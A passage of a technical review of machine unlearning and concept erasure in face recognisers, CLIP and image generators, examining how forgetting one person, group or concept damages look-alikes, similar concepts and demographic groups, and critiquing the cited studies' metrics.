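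With 1,000 people forgotten, centroid push raised the threshold so far that the system identified nobody in the retain set at the strict setting. It still identified 94.3 per cent of them at the looser setting, so a small number of very high false scores must have caused the failure. Ordinary dispersion shows the same pattern with 5,000 people forgotten, identifying 18.5 per cent at the strict setting and 99.0 per cent at the looser one. This kind of damage affects the people whose genuine scores were lowest to begin with, whether or not they resemble the target. If the operator also deleted the forgotten people's gallery entries, much of the damage should disappear.

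The forgotten people also start to match one another. At a threshold that should let through one false match in 10,000, photographs of two different forgotten people matched 26.5 per cent of the time after centroid push, 3.6 per cent after dispersion and 1.2 per cent after hard dispersion. This is probably because these losses only push apart photographs of the same person. They don't specify where the photographs should go or keep forgotten people apart from one another, so photographs of many people can end up in the same region.

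Extended CosFace and the orthonormal frame avoid this. Extended CosFace trains the model to separate each forgotten photograph from all the others, and the frame gives each one a separate destination. For both, the rate of false matches between forgotten people rounds to zero at the same threshold.

The orthonormal frame spreads out the scores. Moving thousands of photographs to fixed destinations distorts the rest of the embedding, so photographs of the same retained person become less consistently similar. The score exceeded by all but one in a thousand genuine pairs dropped from 0.291 to 0.144. Identification of the retain set fell to 69.4 per cent with 1,000 people forgotten and to 44.7 per cent with 5,000. If look-alikes suffer more than others, the difference should appear with the orthonormal frame, because its effect depends on how far each person's embedding moves, whereas a raised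 threshold is the same for everyone.

### Generators that draw a face from its embedding

Some image generators take a face embedding in place of a written prompt. Arc2Face, which is built on Stable Diffusion, takes the 512-number embedding that the face recogniser ArcFace computes from a photograph and draws new pictures of the same person. *PIU* (Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026) alters Arc2Face so that the embedding of the person to be forgotten produces someone else's face.

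Their anchor is another person in the dataset, represented by the average of that person's embeddings. At each step of drawing, the generator predicts the noise to remove from the picture. Let f be the original model's prediction for the target and a its prediction for the anchor. The method trains the new model, when given the target's embedding, to predict

a − η (f − a)

If η were 0, the target's embedding would yield the anchor's prediction. The main comparison uses η = 1, which puts the goal beyond the anchor, on the side away from the target. A second loss term, weighted by λ, keeps the predictions for a retain set close to those of the original model.

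Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues erased 50 people separately, starting from the original model each time. For each erasure, they generated 25 pictures of the target and 25 of retained people, and measured how closely each picture resembled the average embedding of the person it was meant to show. They also adapted three earlier methods to Arc2Face: WID, which was designed to erase people from generators of this kind; UCE, the least-squares method of Gandikota and colleagues; and SISS, which subtracts the influence of chosen training pictures.

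| Model | Erased person's similarity to self | Retained people's similarity to selves |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

PIU and WID erased the target about equally well, but WID lowered similarity for retained people by 0.31 and PIU by only 0.03. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues attribute the difference to WID's lack of a term that protects other people. SISS did about as much damage to retained people as to the target, so it seems to have degraded the generator as a whole. The researchers adapted all three rival methods themselves, and the original developers might have got better results.

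In an experiment on ten targets, forgetting without the preservation term lowered retained people's similarity to themselves from 0.734 in the unaltered model to 0.229, while their similarity to the anchor was 0.395. On average, a picture meant to show an unrelated person looked more like the anchor than like that person. A preservation weight of 5 almost removed this drift, raising similarity to self to 0.700 and lowering similarity to the anchor to 0.038.

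This collateral damage is severe, and a simple measure of picture quality could miss it, because a picture of the anchor may be a good portrait of the wrong person. The size of the drift also suggests that a face doesn't have to resemble the target to be affected, since the retained pictures came from a dataset of thousands of people, most of whom presumably looked little like the target.

For the same reason, PIU's small average loss of 0.03 is weak evidence of how look-alikes fared. With only 25 retained pictures per target, few close look-alikes would have been among them. The choice of anchor also barely affected the average. When Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues raised the anchor's similarity to the target from 0.1 to 0.5, the similarity of retained people to themselves stayed between 0.712 and 0.716.

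### A direct test on look-alikes

Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, chose cases where look-alikes should be most at risk. From 5,956 people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Tok selected the 30 whose three nearest neighbours were closest on average. Each of the 30 was the target in a group that also included their three nearest neighbours and three random people.

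Tok also worked with Arc2Face but left the generator's weights alone. A small trained adapter changes the face embedding before the generator receives it:

new embedding = x + U(Dx), rescaled to length 1

Here x is the original embedding, D reduces its 512 numbers to 8, and U turns those 8 back into 512. Training moves the target's embeddings towards an anchor while keeping the embeddings of the six retained people and a background sample of other faces where they were. The adapter acts on every embedding, so it can disturb those of retained people too.

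A recogniser compared each generated picture with the seven people in the group. A picture counted as correct if the intended person was the closest match and scored above a threshold. Of the pictures of random people, 98 per cent were correct, compared with 80 per cent for the three near neighbours.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that look-alikes lose more, because Tok reports no results for the unaltered generator. If that generator's pictures of the near neighbours were already correct only 80 per cent of the time, the adapter did them no harm. Some gap would exist even without any erasure, because a recogniser is liable to confuse the near neighbours with the target, and the target is one of the seven possible answers.

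Tok used each of the three neighbours in turn as the anchor and measured how well the generator still drew that neighbour.

| Person | Average similarity to the target | Correct pictures when serving as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.87 | 53.9% |
| Second nearest | 0.34 | 92.2% |
| Third nearest | 0.29 | 94.3% |

Tok concludes that the nearest neighbour is the worst anchor, partly because its own pictures suffer most, but the averages suggest that those pictures were wrong nearly half the time whichever neighbour the adapter sent the target to. Across all three neighbours, about 80 per cent of pictures were correct whichever one was the anchor. When the third nearest was the anchor, 94.3 per cent of its pictures were correct, and the average for the three was 79.9 per cent. If the second nearest stayed near 92 per cent, the nearest must have scored about 53 per cent, almost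 exactly what it scored as the anchor.

Nearly all of the gap between near neighbours and random people therefore comes from one person in each group. The second and third neighbours average about 93 per cent, only 5 points below random people. That smaller gap may be collateral damage, or it may have existed before the erasure.

Tok also protected all six retained people directly by training the adapter on three photographs of each, and generated the test pictures from those same photographs. The results do not show what would happen to a look-alike outside the retain set, or to a protected one whose picture was generated from a new photograph.

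The anchor can also suffer if the model draws them too often. When Tok redirected targets to the least similar of the three neighbours, every generated picture in which the system detected a face matched the anchor, so anyone who asked for the erased person would have received a recognisable picture of somebody else. Tok warns that this may pass the privacy risk to the anchor and recommends using synthetic faces or consenting people as anchors. Measures of how well the model still draws the anchor would not detect this harm.

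### One person under two names

A similarity of 0.87 is suspiciously high for two different people. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues matched each photograph in CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, with the most similar other photograph. The similarities had two peaks, one near 0.8 for photographs of the same person and one near 0.25 for different people. Pairs above 0.6 almost always showed the same person. The researchers also warn that a search for an anchor at a similarity of 0.4 or 0.5 can return the target under another label.

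Tok's figure compares averages of several photographs, which score higher than single photographs because averaging removes much of the variation in pose and lighting. This can be corrected for. Suppose photographs under one label have an average similarity of s, and photographs under two different labels have an average similarity of c. The averages of n and k photographs then have a cosine similarity of

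c / √[(s + (1 − s)/n) × (s + (1 − s)/k)]

Zakharov measured s, the similarity between photographs of the same person, at about 0.62 in CelebA, though with a different recogniser. Tok compared an average of 3 photographs with an average of a dozen or more. Given these figures, a similarity of 0.87 between the averages implies that c, the similarity between photographs of the target and photographs of the nearest neighbour, would be about 0.60, almost as high as s.

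Tok's selection method would favour such pairs. Among all eligible people, the average similarity to the three nearest neighbours was 0.27. In the 30 selected groups, the second and third neighbours were hardly closer, at 0.34 and 0.29. These cases were extreme because each had a single very close neighbour, as a duplicate label would produce.

Duplicates would also explain the errors. If two labels belong to one person, a recogniser can do little better than guess between them, and both results were close to an even split. The recogniser labelled the nearest neighbour's pictures correctly 54 per cent of the time. When that neighbour was the anchor, 52 per cent of the target's pictures still matched the target and 48 per cent matched the anchor.

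Even so, similar averages don't prove that two labels belong to one person. Twins or close relatives could also score highly, and Tok's 30 pairs may include both cases. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) used similar averages only to find candidates, and then compared individual photographs. They required several photographs under each label to match a photograph under the other at 0.60 or more, with at least two different photographs on each side among the matches. This check would be easy to apply to Tok's pairs, and generating the same pictures without the adapter would supply the missing baseline.

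Duplicate labels are common enough to matter. Dias and colleagues found them in MS1MV3, a training set of 93,431 labels that other researchers had already cleaned. *A Method for Curation of Web-Scraped Face Image Datasets* (2020) describes the same fault in another collection, where it causes unusually high test scores for pairs labeled as different people.

The consequences are worse in a test of erasure, because a duplicate can make a successful erasure look like damage. If engineers erase someone who also appears under a second label, a successful erasure should make photographs under both labels unrecognisable. The test would then count the second label as a retained person who had been harmed, and as the erased person's closest look-alike. If the second label is in the retain set, training will also push the model to keep recognising the person it is supposed to forget.

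The fault does not affect all groups equally. In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021) checked labels in CelebA and LFW by hand and found people, almost all with non-Western names, split across several labels because of variant spellings. One label read "Eesha Koppikhar" for Isha Koppikhar. A study that looks for people with very close neighbours in CelebA may therefore select too many people with non-Western names and report damage to look-alikes who are really the same people. It could then find a racial disparity caused entirely by spelling.

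### Race, sex and age

None of the five erasure studies reports its results for retained people by race, sex or age. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues came closest by choosing their 50 targets to balance race and gender. This makes their averages less dependent on one group of targets, but they do not say whether erasing women harmed other women more than men. Haruna and colleagues did compare groups, but they did so in CLIP, and their target was a demographic label rather than a person.

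The damage may differ between groups. Dooley and colleagues found that the academic recognisers they tested were less accurate for women and for people with darker skin, but commercial systems were too accurate for them to detect major disparities. If more people in those groups score just above the threshold, an erasure that raises the threshold will harm those groups more, whoever the target was.

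Öztürk and colleagues' experiment could be extended to test this. Researchers would record each outsider's similarity to the nearest forgotten person, their demographic group, and whether the system identified them before and after the erasure. Comparing outsiders who were equally similar to a forgotten person and had similar scores before the erasure would then separate the effect of resemblance from that of group membership. A control model given the same extra training, but with nobody to forget, would show how much of the loss comes from the forgetting itself.

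## What happens to other groups when an image classifier forgets one?

Haruna and colleagues made CLIP stop labelling people as young women and then checked how it labelled everyone else. Under their simplest method, no retained group did worse and old women did far better. Under the method that harmed retained groups most, the damage fell on men. These results seem to conflict with their conclusion that forgetting a group shifts bias onto the most similar group, in this case old women. When other researchers trained classifiers further or retrained them from scratch, the heaviest losses did fall on whatever most resembled the forgotten material.

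### A four-way classifier

CLIP can sort pictures into categories it wasn't trained to use. The experimenter writes a caption for each category, and CLIP assigns each picture to the category whose caption embedding is most similar to the picture's embedding. Haruna and colleagues used CLIP to sort the celebrity photographs in CelebA into four categories (young women, old women, young men and old men). They chose young women, the dominant group, as the group for CLIP to forget.

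They compared three methods, none of which retrains the model:

- Prompt Erasure takes "young woman" out of the running, so each picture gets the best-scoring of the other three labels.
- Prompt Reweighting also suppresses that label, but it shifts the balance among the other three as well.
- The Refusal Vector keeps all four labels. It projects out the direction that separates the average young woman from the average of everyone else.

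The table gives the percentage of each group that the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP labelled correctly, calculated from the changes, averages and gaps that Haruna and colleagues report.

| Group | Unaltered | Prompt Erasure | Prompt Reweighting | Refusal Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women (target) | 99 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Old women | 26 | 97 | 96 | 26 |
| Young men | 92 | 93 | 78 | 63 |
| Old men | 45 | 45 | 74 | 11 |

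The unaltered classifier was poor at recognising age and labelled most old women as young. The captions may partly explain this. CelebA tags each face only as young or not young, so its "old" women may include many in their forties, and few people would caption those pictures "old woman".

### A gain that counts as damage

Haruna and colleagues measure side effects with a "redistribution score", the average size of the change in accuracy across the three retained groups, whether up or down. Under Prompt Erasure the score is 24.03. Average accuracy on the retained groups rose by the same amount, from 54.54 to 78.57 per cent. The two figures match because no retained group lost accuracy.

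Prompt Erasure could not have lowered accuracy on any retained group, because it relabels only the pictures that CLIP used to label "young woman", and that label was wrong for anyone in a retained group. For example, if CLIP scores a picture of an old woman at 0.27 for "young woman", 0.26 for "old woman" and 0.20 for each of the male labels, removing "young woman" leaves "old woman" with the highest score, and CLIP labels her correctly. Accuracy on old women rose by 71 points, so about 71 per cent of them must have had "young woman" as their top label and "old woman" as their second.

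Separating gains from losses changes the ranking of the methods:

| Method | Redistribution score | Part due to gains | Part due to losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Erasure | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Prompt Reweighting | 38 | 33 | 5 |
| Refusal Vector | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The Refusal Vector has the best score but does the most harm. Prompt Reweighting has the worst score, but most of that score comes from old women and old men whom CLIP now labels correctly. Its harm to retained groups is a 14-point loss for young men, probably because it makes CLIP more likely to label any man as old.

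Haruna and colleagues also report a "demographic parity gap", which rises from 0.73 to 0.97 under Prompt Erasure and falls to 0.53 under the Refusal Vector. Their figures match the difference in accuracy between the most and least accurately labelled groups, including the forgotten one. Successful forgetting reduces one group's accuracy to zero, so it will nearly always look unfair on this measure.

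Among the three retained groups, every method narrows the gap, from about 67 points to 52 under Prompt Erasure, 22 under Prompt Reweighting and 52 under the Refusal Vector. Haruna and colleagues recommend the Refusal Vector when fairness is the main goal, but it narrows the gap by making CLIP worse at labelling men. Old women were the worst-labelled group before the change, at 26 per cent, and old men were afterwards, at 11 per cent.

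### Where do the young women go?

Prompt Erasure harms young women, the group it makes CLIP forget. CLIP labelled 99 per cent of them correctly before the erasure and now mislabels them all. This follows from the erasure's aim, but their photographs are still in the collection with false labels.

Haruna and colleagues say that after CLIP forgets "young woman", it classifies young women as old women. They say the shift follows gender because CLIP places young women closer to old women (0.945) than to young men (0.885). They are probably right that young women are reclassified as old women, because CLIP seldom confused the sexes, since removing "young woman" corrected fewer than 1 per cent of young men. The rise in accuracy on old women is not evidence of this reclassification, because that figure counts only photographs of old women. Their clearest direct evidence is one example face, which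 CLIP reclassified from "young woman" to "old woman".

A four-by-four confusion table, with a row for each true group and a column for each assigned label, would answer the question. The row for young women, for example, would show what share of them CLIP now labels as old women, young men or old men.

Accuracy on old women can rise sharply while the label "old woman" becomes much less reliable. Suppose the test contained 100 people from each group and, after the erasure, every young woman was labeled "old woman". Among women, the label would then cover 97 old women and 100 young women, so it would be wrong more than half the time. Before the erasure, it covered about 26 old women and at most one young woman. The label would be even less reliable in CelebA, where young women outnumber old women.

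The two other versions of CLIP, ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16, behaved similarly. Accuracy on old women rose by more than 60 points under both prompt methods, and the Refusal Vector again narrowed the reported gap. Haruna and colleagues attribute the pattern to CLIP's training data. The pattern appears in all three versions, so it does not depend on one architecture, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the training method.

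### The nearest group escapes

The Refusal Vector lowered accuracy by 29.9 points for young men and 34.5 for old men, and raised it by 0.1 for old women. These results contradict the claim by Haruna and colleagues that it degrades all groups uniformly. If damage simply increased with similarity to the target, old women should have lost the most.

Accuracy for old women may have changed so little partly because CLIP labelled only 26 per cent of them correctly to begin with, so it could not have fallen as much as it did for either group of men. A net change of 0.1 could also result from many individual gains and losses that cancel out.

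The more important reason is that the method removes a difference between averages, which is not the same direction as the target's own embedding. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one for gender (+1 for women, −1 for men) and one for age (+1 for young, −1 for old). Young women sit at (1, 1), and the other three groups average (−⅓, −⅓). The difference points along (1, 1), and removing that direction has these effects:

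- young women move from (1, 1) to (0, 0)
- old men move from (−1, −1) to (0, 0)
- old women stay at (1, −1)
- young men stay at (−1, 1)

Old men, who share neither attribute with the target, end up in the same place as the target, while old women do not move. In CLIP the gender gap is wider than the age gap, but young women and old men would still coincide as long as the age gap is the same for both sexes. The example fits the heavy loss among old men and the shift towards the young-woman direction in the one old man's face that Haruna and colleagues examined. It does not explain why young men lost 30 points. Part of the reason may be that CLIP's label vectors come from captions and need not lie near the group averages.

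The prediction that neighbours are harmed most is therefore too imprecise. The damage to a group depends on how far its embedding extends along the direction that the method removes. The similarity of 0.945 is between whole embeddings, and much of it probably reflects what all photographs of faces have in common.

### Why more strength brings the target back

Haruna and colleagues also varied the strength of the projection from 0 to 3. Forgetting increased up to a strength of 1 and then decreased. They attribute the decrease to overshooting, which partly restores the original geometry. The same curve would follow from simple algebra if the method changes both the image embeddings and the label vectors.

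Let d be the removed direction, with length 1, x a picture's embedding and w a label's vector. At strength s, the method replaces x with x − s(x·d)d and w with w − s(w·d)d. The new score is

x·w − (2s − s²)(x·d)(w·d)

The coefficient 2s − s² measures how much of the direction's contribution has gone:

| Strength s | Coefficient 2s − s² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 |
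| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 |

At a strength of 1, the direction contributes nothing. At 2, both vectors are mirror images of the originals, so the angle between them is unchanged and the classifier should behave as if it had not been altered. At 3, the direction contributes four times as much as it did originally.

If this explanation is right, strengths of 0.5 and 1.5 should give identical results, as should 0 and 2. This is easy to check because Haruna and colleagues tested all four. If the method changed only the pictures, the coefficient would be s, and a strength of 2 would reverse the direction's contribution instead of restoring it. If it changed both, strengths above 1 are weaker or reversed versions of the same edit, and the curve doesn't measure how hard young women are to forget.

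### Is perfect erasure impossible here?

The Refusal Vector never reduced accuracy on young women to zero, and Haruna and colleagues say that doing so is geometrically impossible. The average embedding of young women has a similarity of 0.929 to the average embedding of the retained groups, and the researchers cite *LEACE* for the idea that exact linear erasure works best when these two averages are at a right angle.

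*LEACE* contains no such condition. Its theorem requires the two groups to have equal averages after the change, whatever the angle between them was before. The paper also proves that Mean Projection, an earlier method that removes the difference between two group averages (as the Refusal Vector does at a strength of 1), always meets this requirement.

The edit is smaller when the two averages are more similar. If they have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.929, removing the difference between them shortens each by less than 2 per cent, compared with 29 per cent if they are at a right angle.

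Accuracy on young women could stay at 64 per cent because the theorem guarantees only that no linear classifier beats a constant guess. A classifier that answers "young woman" for every picture makes a constant guess and is right about every young woman.

A better test would compare the 64 per cent with how often CLIP gives the same label to other people. If it also labelled 64 per cent of old men as young women, the label would no longer distinguish the two groups. The missing confusion table would also supply the rates for other people.

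Haruna and colleagues go further and say that when the averages are this similar, no method of this kind can forget a group without harming fairness for others. Their own results include a counterexample, Prompt Erasure, at least if harm means lower accuracy for a retained group. It stopped CLIP from using the label without lowering accuracy for any retained group. But it left the embeddings untouched, so anyone who restored the caption would recover the old classifier.

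The study covers one dataset and one forgotten group, and the results depend heavily on which group is forgotten. Prompt Erasure can help only the retained people to whom CLIP had given the target's label. CLIP already labels 99 per cent of young women correctly, so erasing "old woman" could raise their accuracy by about 1 point at most. The redistribution score would probably be much smaller, even though every old woman would now have a false label. Haruna and colleagues acknowledge that other targets may behave differently and leave open whether retraining the model would produce the same pattern.

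### Forgetting by further training

In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP further to make it forget particular kinds of animals. They grouped ImageNet pictures into broad classes with four kinds in each, then tried to make CLIP forget one kind, such as marmosets, but still recognise the other monkeys. Gradient ascent on the forgotten kind reduced accuracy on the other kinds in its class from 54.7 to 0.9 per cent, and accuracy across all of ImageNet from 59.8 to 32.2 per cent.

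The siblings lost far more than the average category, as the theory predicts, but they shared the target's caption as well as its appearance. The training pushed pictures of marmosets away from the word "monkey", which CLIP also uses to recognize every other monkey. An equivalent experiment on people would push photographs of young women away from the caption "a woman". Old women would then be at risk both because they look similar to young women and because they share that caption.

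A group can also change when the model forgets its opposite. *UNO* (2025) describes a method that made a generator trained on CelebA stop producing male faces. Faces that were already female changed too, gaining more eye make-up and stronger feminine features. In another test, where the target was men with dark hair, the generator could have changed either the hair or the sex, and it changed the sex. Forgetting a combination of attributes can therefore alter one much more than the other, and which one changes determines which retained group the altered faces resemble.

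### When people from one group ask to be forgotten

A classifier can also lose accuracy on a group when engineers delete some of its members' photographs without meaning to make the classifier forget the group itself. De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*. In one test, a network judged whether people in CelebA were blond, and all the deleted photographs showed blond men. In another, a network estimated age in FairFace, a collection of faces labeled by race, and the deleted photographs showed African Americans aged 20 to 29.

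The table gives accuracy on new photographs from the affected group, in per cent.

| Photographs deleted | Original | Retrained | Retrained with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of blond men | 40.6 | 34.4 | 41.3 |
| 90% of blond men | 41.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 |
| Half of African Americans aged 20–29 | 71.2 | 58.7 | 69.6 |
| 90% of African Americans aged 20–29 | 69.0 | 37.1 | 53.9 |

Overall accuracy fell by less than 1 point in all four retrained models, so an average over everyone would have hidden the loss. The usual measure of demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives a positive label, would have hidden it too. After half of the blond men's photographs were removed, the parity gap between men and women rose only from 18.7 to 18.9 points. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning improved parity by up to 97 per cent in a network that detects smiles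 in CelebA, but this result calls for caution because groups can receive positive labels at equal rates and still have unequal error rates.

The people harmed here are very similar to those whose photographs were removed, since they share both the demographic attribute and the correct answer. The damage probably occurs because the remaining photographs give a distorted picture of the group. A network trained on hardly any African Americans in their twenties learns to associate Black faces with other ages. This cause differs from the overlap that makes an edit spread, since retraining produced the damage without editing the old weights.

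This is a problem for research that treats the retrained model as the ideal. When 90 per cent of the blond men's photographs were deleted, two faster methods nearly matched the retrained model, which scored 25.4 per cent on blond men. SalUn, which trains on random labels, scored 25.0 per cent, and SCRUB, which pushes the network's answers on the deleted photographs away from its original ones, scored 26.3. By the retrained model's standard, they did almost no collateral damage, even though both scored about 15 points lower on blond men than the original model.

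The size of the group also matters. When De Min and colleagues deleted photographs of blond men and of women who were not blond in the same run, accuracy on the women barely changed, even as their share of the data fell from 44 to 7 per cent. Blond men fell from 0.8 to 0.1 per cent of the data, and accuracy on them dropped by about 20 points. But large groups can also lose accuracy. Accuracy on African Americans in their twenties, whom De Min and colleagues count among FairFace's larger groups, fell 32 points when all the deleted photographs came from that group.

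An earlier study, *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), also deleted data from one group at a time, either privileged or unprivileged, and found no significant loss of performance. It used small networks and tables of data instead of photographs, so the two results may not conflict.

Reweighting, the remedy in the last column of the table, samples the group's remaining photographs more often during retraining. If half of a group's photographs are deleted, each remaining one gets twice its former weight in the sampling. This restored nearly all the lost accuracy when half the photographs were deleted, but only part of it when 90 per cent were. Reweighting also needs enough photographs to repeat. In a third dataset, of birds, the smallest group had 56 photographs, and deleting 90 per cent of them left about six. Retraining cut accuracy on that group from 55.9 to 41.7 per cent, and reweighting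 raised it only to 43.0 per cent, because the network overfitted the few photographs that remained.

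## Does an image generator lose what resembles the erased concept?

When researchers erase an object or an artist's style from Stable Diffusion, similar objects and styles generally degrade more than random ones. The same is true of celebrities on average, although the main studies do not separate people who look like the target from people who share the target's name or background. Concepts that the generator already drew badly are also at risk, sometimes regardless of what researchers erase.

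### A map of damage between concepts

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how erasing each of 25 ImageNet concepts affects the others. The concepts formed five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group had a lead concept, such as the English springer (a spaniel), and four relatives. The researchers found the relatives by generating 500 pictures of the lead concept and noting which other labels were among an image classifier's top ten guesses for each picture. "Clumber spaniel" appeared for 315 of the 500 springer pictures, and "Border collie" for 39.

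They then erased one concept at a time by training the generator to treat its name like an empty prompt. After each erasure, they generated 500 pictures of every concept and counted a picture as recognised if the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses. The damage that erasing concept e does to concept j is

Δ(e, j) = share of j's pictures recognised before − share recognised after

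Calculating this for every pair gives a network, with an arrow from each erased concept to each concept that it damages.

The strong effects were mostly limited to the erased concept's own group. Erasing the English springer sharply lowered the scores of the other dogs but left nearly everything else unchanged. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity, which were outside the five groups, also had little effect on most of the 25 concepts. The pattern held in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later version trained on different data.

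Erasing one concept could damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. Cosine similarity cannot fully predict this damage because it is the same in both directions. The share formula for ROME can give a different value in each direction.

Bui and colleagues also varied the anchor. A synonym caused the least damage but barely erased the target. Of the other anchors, a close relative, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer, preserved other concepts best, while an unrelated anchor did about as much harm as an empty prompt. This fits the theory, because a nearby anchor requires a smaller correction, so less of it spreads to other concepts. With every anchor, the damage was confined to concepts similar to the target.

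However, only the strong effects are local. When Bui and colleagues used stricter measures, such as requiring the classifier's first guess to be right, they also found weak damage to more distant concepts.

### Concepts that were weak to begin with

Two concepts, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells), lost accuracy whatever the researchers erased. This happened even when the generator forgot the English springer, a dog that resembles neither. The unaltered model drew the two recognisably only about 60 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for most of the others. One failed picture of an oboe showed a man and no oboe.

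In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two weak and vulnerable concepts were "bell cote" and "projector", so vulnerability seems to depend on how well a particular model draws a concept rather than on anything specific to oboes.

A simple calculation shows why a weak baseline could matter. Suppose the quality scores of pictures of a concept follow a bell curve, and the classifier recognises every picture that scores above a fixed threshold. Then suppose an erasure lowers all the scores by half a standard deviation.

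| Recognised before | Recognised after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 |
| 95.0% | 87.4% | 7.6 |
| 60.0% | 40.3% | 19.7 |

The disturbance is the same in every row, but the weakest concept loses about 50 times as many points as the strongest. The same thing happens to people whose match scores are just above a face recogniser's threshold.

An erasure may disturb a dissimilar concept without lowering its score, because the generator drew it so well before that the classifier still recognises it. The damage can then seem more confined to similar concepts than it is. A fair comparison therefore needs similar and dissimilar concepts that had similar scores before the erasure.

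A weak baseline alone does not reliably predict how much recognition a concept will lose. In a further experiment, Bui and colleagues erased all 25 concepts at once and tested 75 others, 25 similar to the erased ones and 50 not. One method they tested, ESD, trains the generator to steer away from the target. It reduced average recognition from 97.6 to 61.2 per cent for the similar concepts and from 96.3 to 77.5 per cent for the others. The two sets had almost equal baselines, so the difference in loss, about 18 points, is good evidence that similarity matters.

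Within the dissimilar set, insects had the weakest baseline, at 78.6 per cent, and lost 12 points. The "craft" category started at 99.2 per cent and lost 35 points. These figures are averages over several concepts, so a weak concept could still have dropped sharply, but the rule clearly has exceptions.

Similarity as people judge it also didn't consistently predict the losses. The five concepts chosen as similar to the erased dogs, which included the Chihuahua, the red fox and the hyena, lost only 6 points. The erased instruments were all wind instruments, yet the organ, grand piano, guitar, drum and cello lost 65 points on average. Laptops, televisions and other devices lost 70 points after the generator forgot cassette players, projectors and similar equipment.

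### Which kinds of resemblance matter?

Amara and colleagues compared different relationships between an erased concept and its neighbours. They erased one concept at a time, generated pictures of its neighbours, and used CLIP to check whether each picture matched its prompt. For example, they prompted for a tree kangaroo after erasing the koala, and for the style of Albrecht Altdorfer after erasing that of Hieronymus Bosch.

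The table gives the percentage of pictures of neighbours that CLIP classified correctly. Receler and AdvUnlearn train the model to resist prompts designed to bring the target back. MACE, by Lu and colleagues, combines an edit calculated from a formula with a small trained module for each target.

| Relationship to the target | Unaltered | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks similar | 85.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 64.3 |
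| Similar artistic style | 69.0 | 22.8 | 49.2 | 27.4 |
| Same wider category | 92.1 | 36.7 | 66.9 | 60.1 |
| Often mentioned together | 88.5 | 57.5 | 70.7 | 64.6 |

Erasure damaged every kind of neighbouring concept. Members of the same wider category, such as koi when goldfish was erased, lost more than concepts chosen because they look similar. Concepts that people often mention together with the erased one lost about as much as visually similar ones under MACE, and more under the other two methods. A generator takes words as input, so closeness in language could be enough to spread the damage. But some of these pairs, such as the sun and the moon, also look alike, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of language from that of appearance.

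UCE, the least-squares method of Gandikota and colleagues, did far less harm. Accuracy fell only from 85.0 to 82.7 per cent on visually similar neighbours, and from 69.0 to 61.0 per cent on similar artists. This is partly because UCE erased less. In the test of visually similar objects, CLIP still recognised the target in 42 per cent of UCE's pictures, compared with 8 to 25 per cent for the other methods.

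These figures show that erasing a concept also damages similar ones, but they include no unrelated concepts for comparison. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether the damage depends on similarity to the erased concept in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They combined each of 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials, any of which could be left out. This gave 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car". They erased concepts with six methods and tested everything the generator was supposed to keep.

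They measured distance in two ways. One was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two phrases. This suits Stable Diffusion 1.4 because the model receives its prompts through a CLIP text encoder. The other was the number of attributes you would have to add, remove or change to turn one phrase into the other. On both measures, accuracy on the retained concepts rose with their distance from the target. Saha and colleagues found similar results in three versions of Stable Diffusion.

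In one example, the generator could no longer draw a blue chair after any of the methods tested had made it forget "blue couch". In another, erasing "red car" damaged "red bus". The shared colour word may contribute to the damage, along with the similarity between the objects.

Average accuracy across all retained concepts fell from 92 per cent to between 53 and 67 per cent, depending on the method. This loss is much larger than some other tests have found, probably because the retained concepts included very close neighbours of the target, such as "blue car" when the target is "red car".

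### Similar concepts against random ones

Wei and colleagues made the most direct comparison. For each target, they compared five similar concepts from ChatGPT with random concepts of the same kind (15 for objects and celebrities, ten for artists). They generated 30 pictures per prompt and used specialised classifiers to check whether each picture showed the intended object, person or style.

The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed the right thing. It covers four methods applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, including CA, which trains the generator to draw something broader in place of the target, such as "animal" for "cat".

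| Model | Objects: random | Objects: similar | Celebrities: random | Celebrities: similar | Styles: random | Styles: similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.4 | 94.5 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| ESD | 87.8 | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.6 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| UCE | 93.4 | 86.0 | 86.6 | 81.4 | 39.7 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 91.6 | 79.4 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| CA | 94.4 | 94.2 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 39.5 | 27.7 |

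The baselines for random and similar concepts are not always equal, so the next table compares how much each set's scores changed. It shows how many more points the similar concepts lost than the random ones or, where scores rose, how many fewer they gained.

| Method | Objects | Celebrities | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 13.3 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| UCE | 7.5 | 8.7 | 10.7 |
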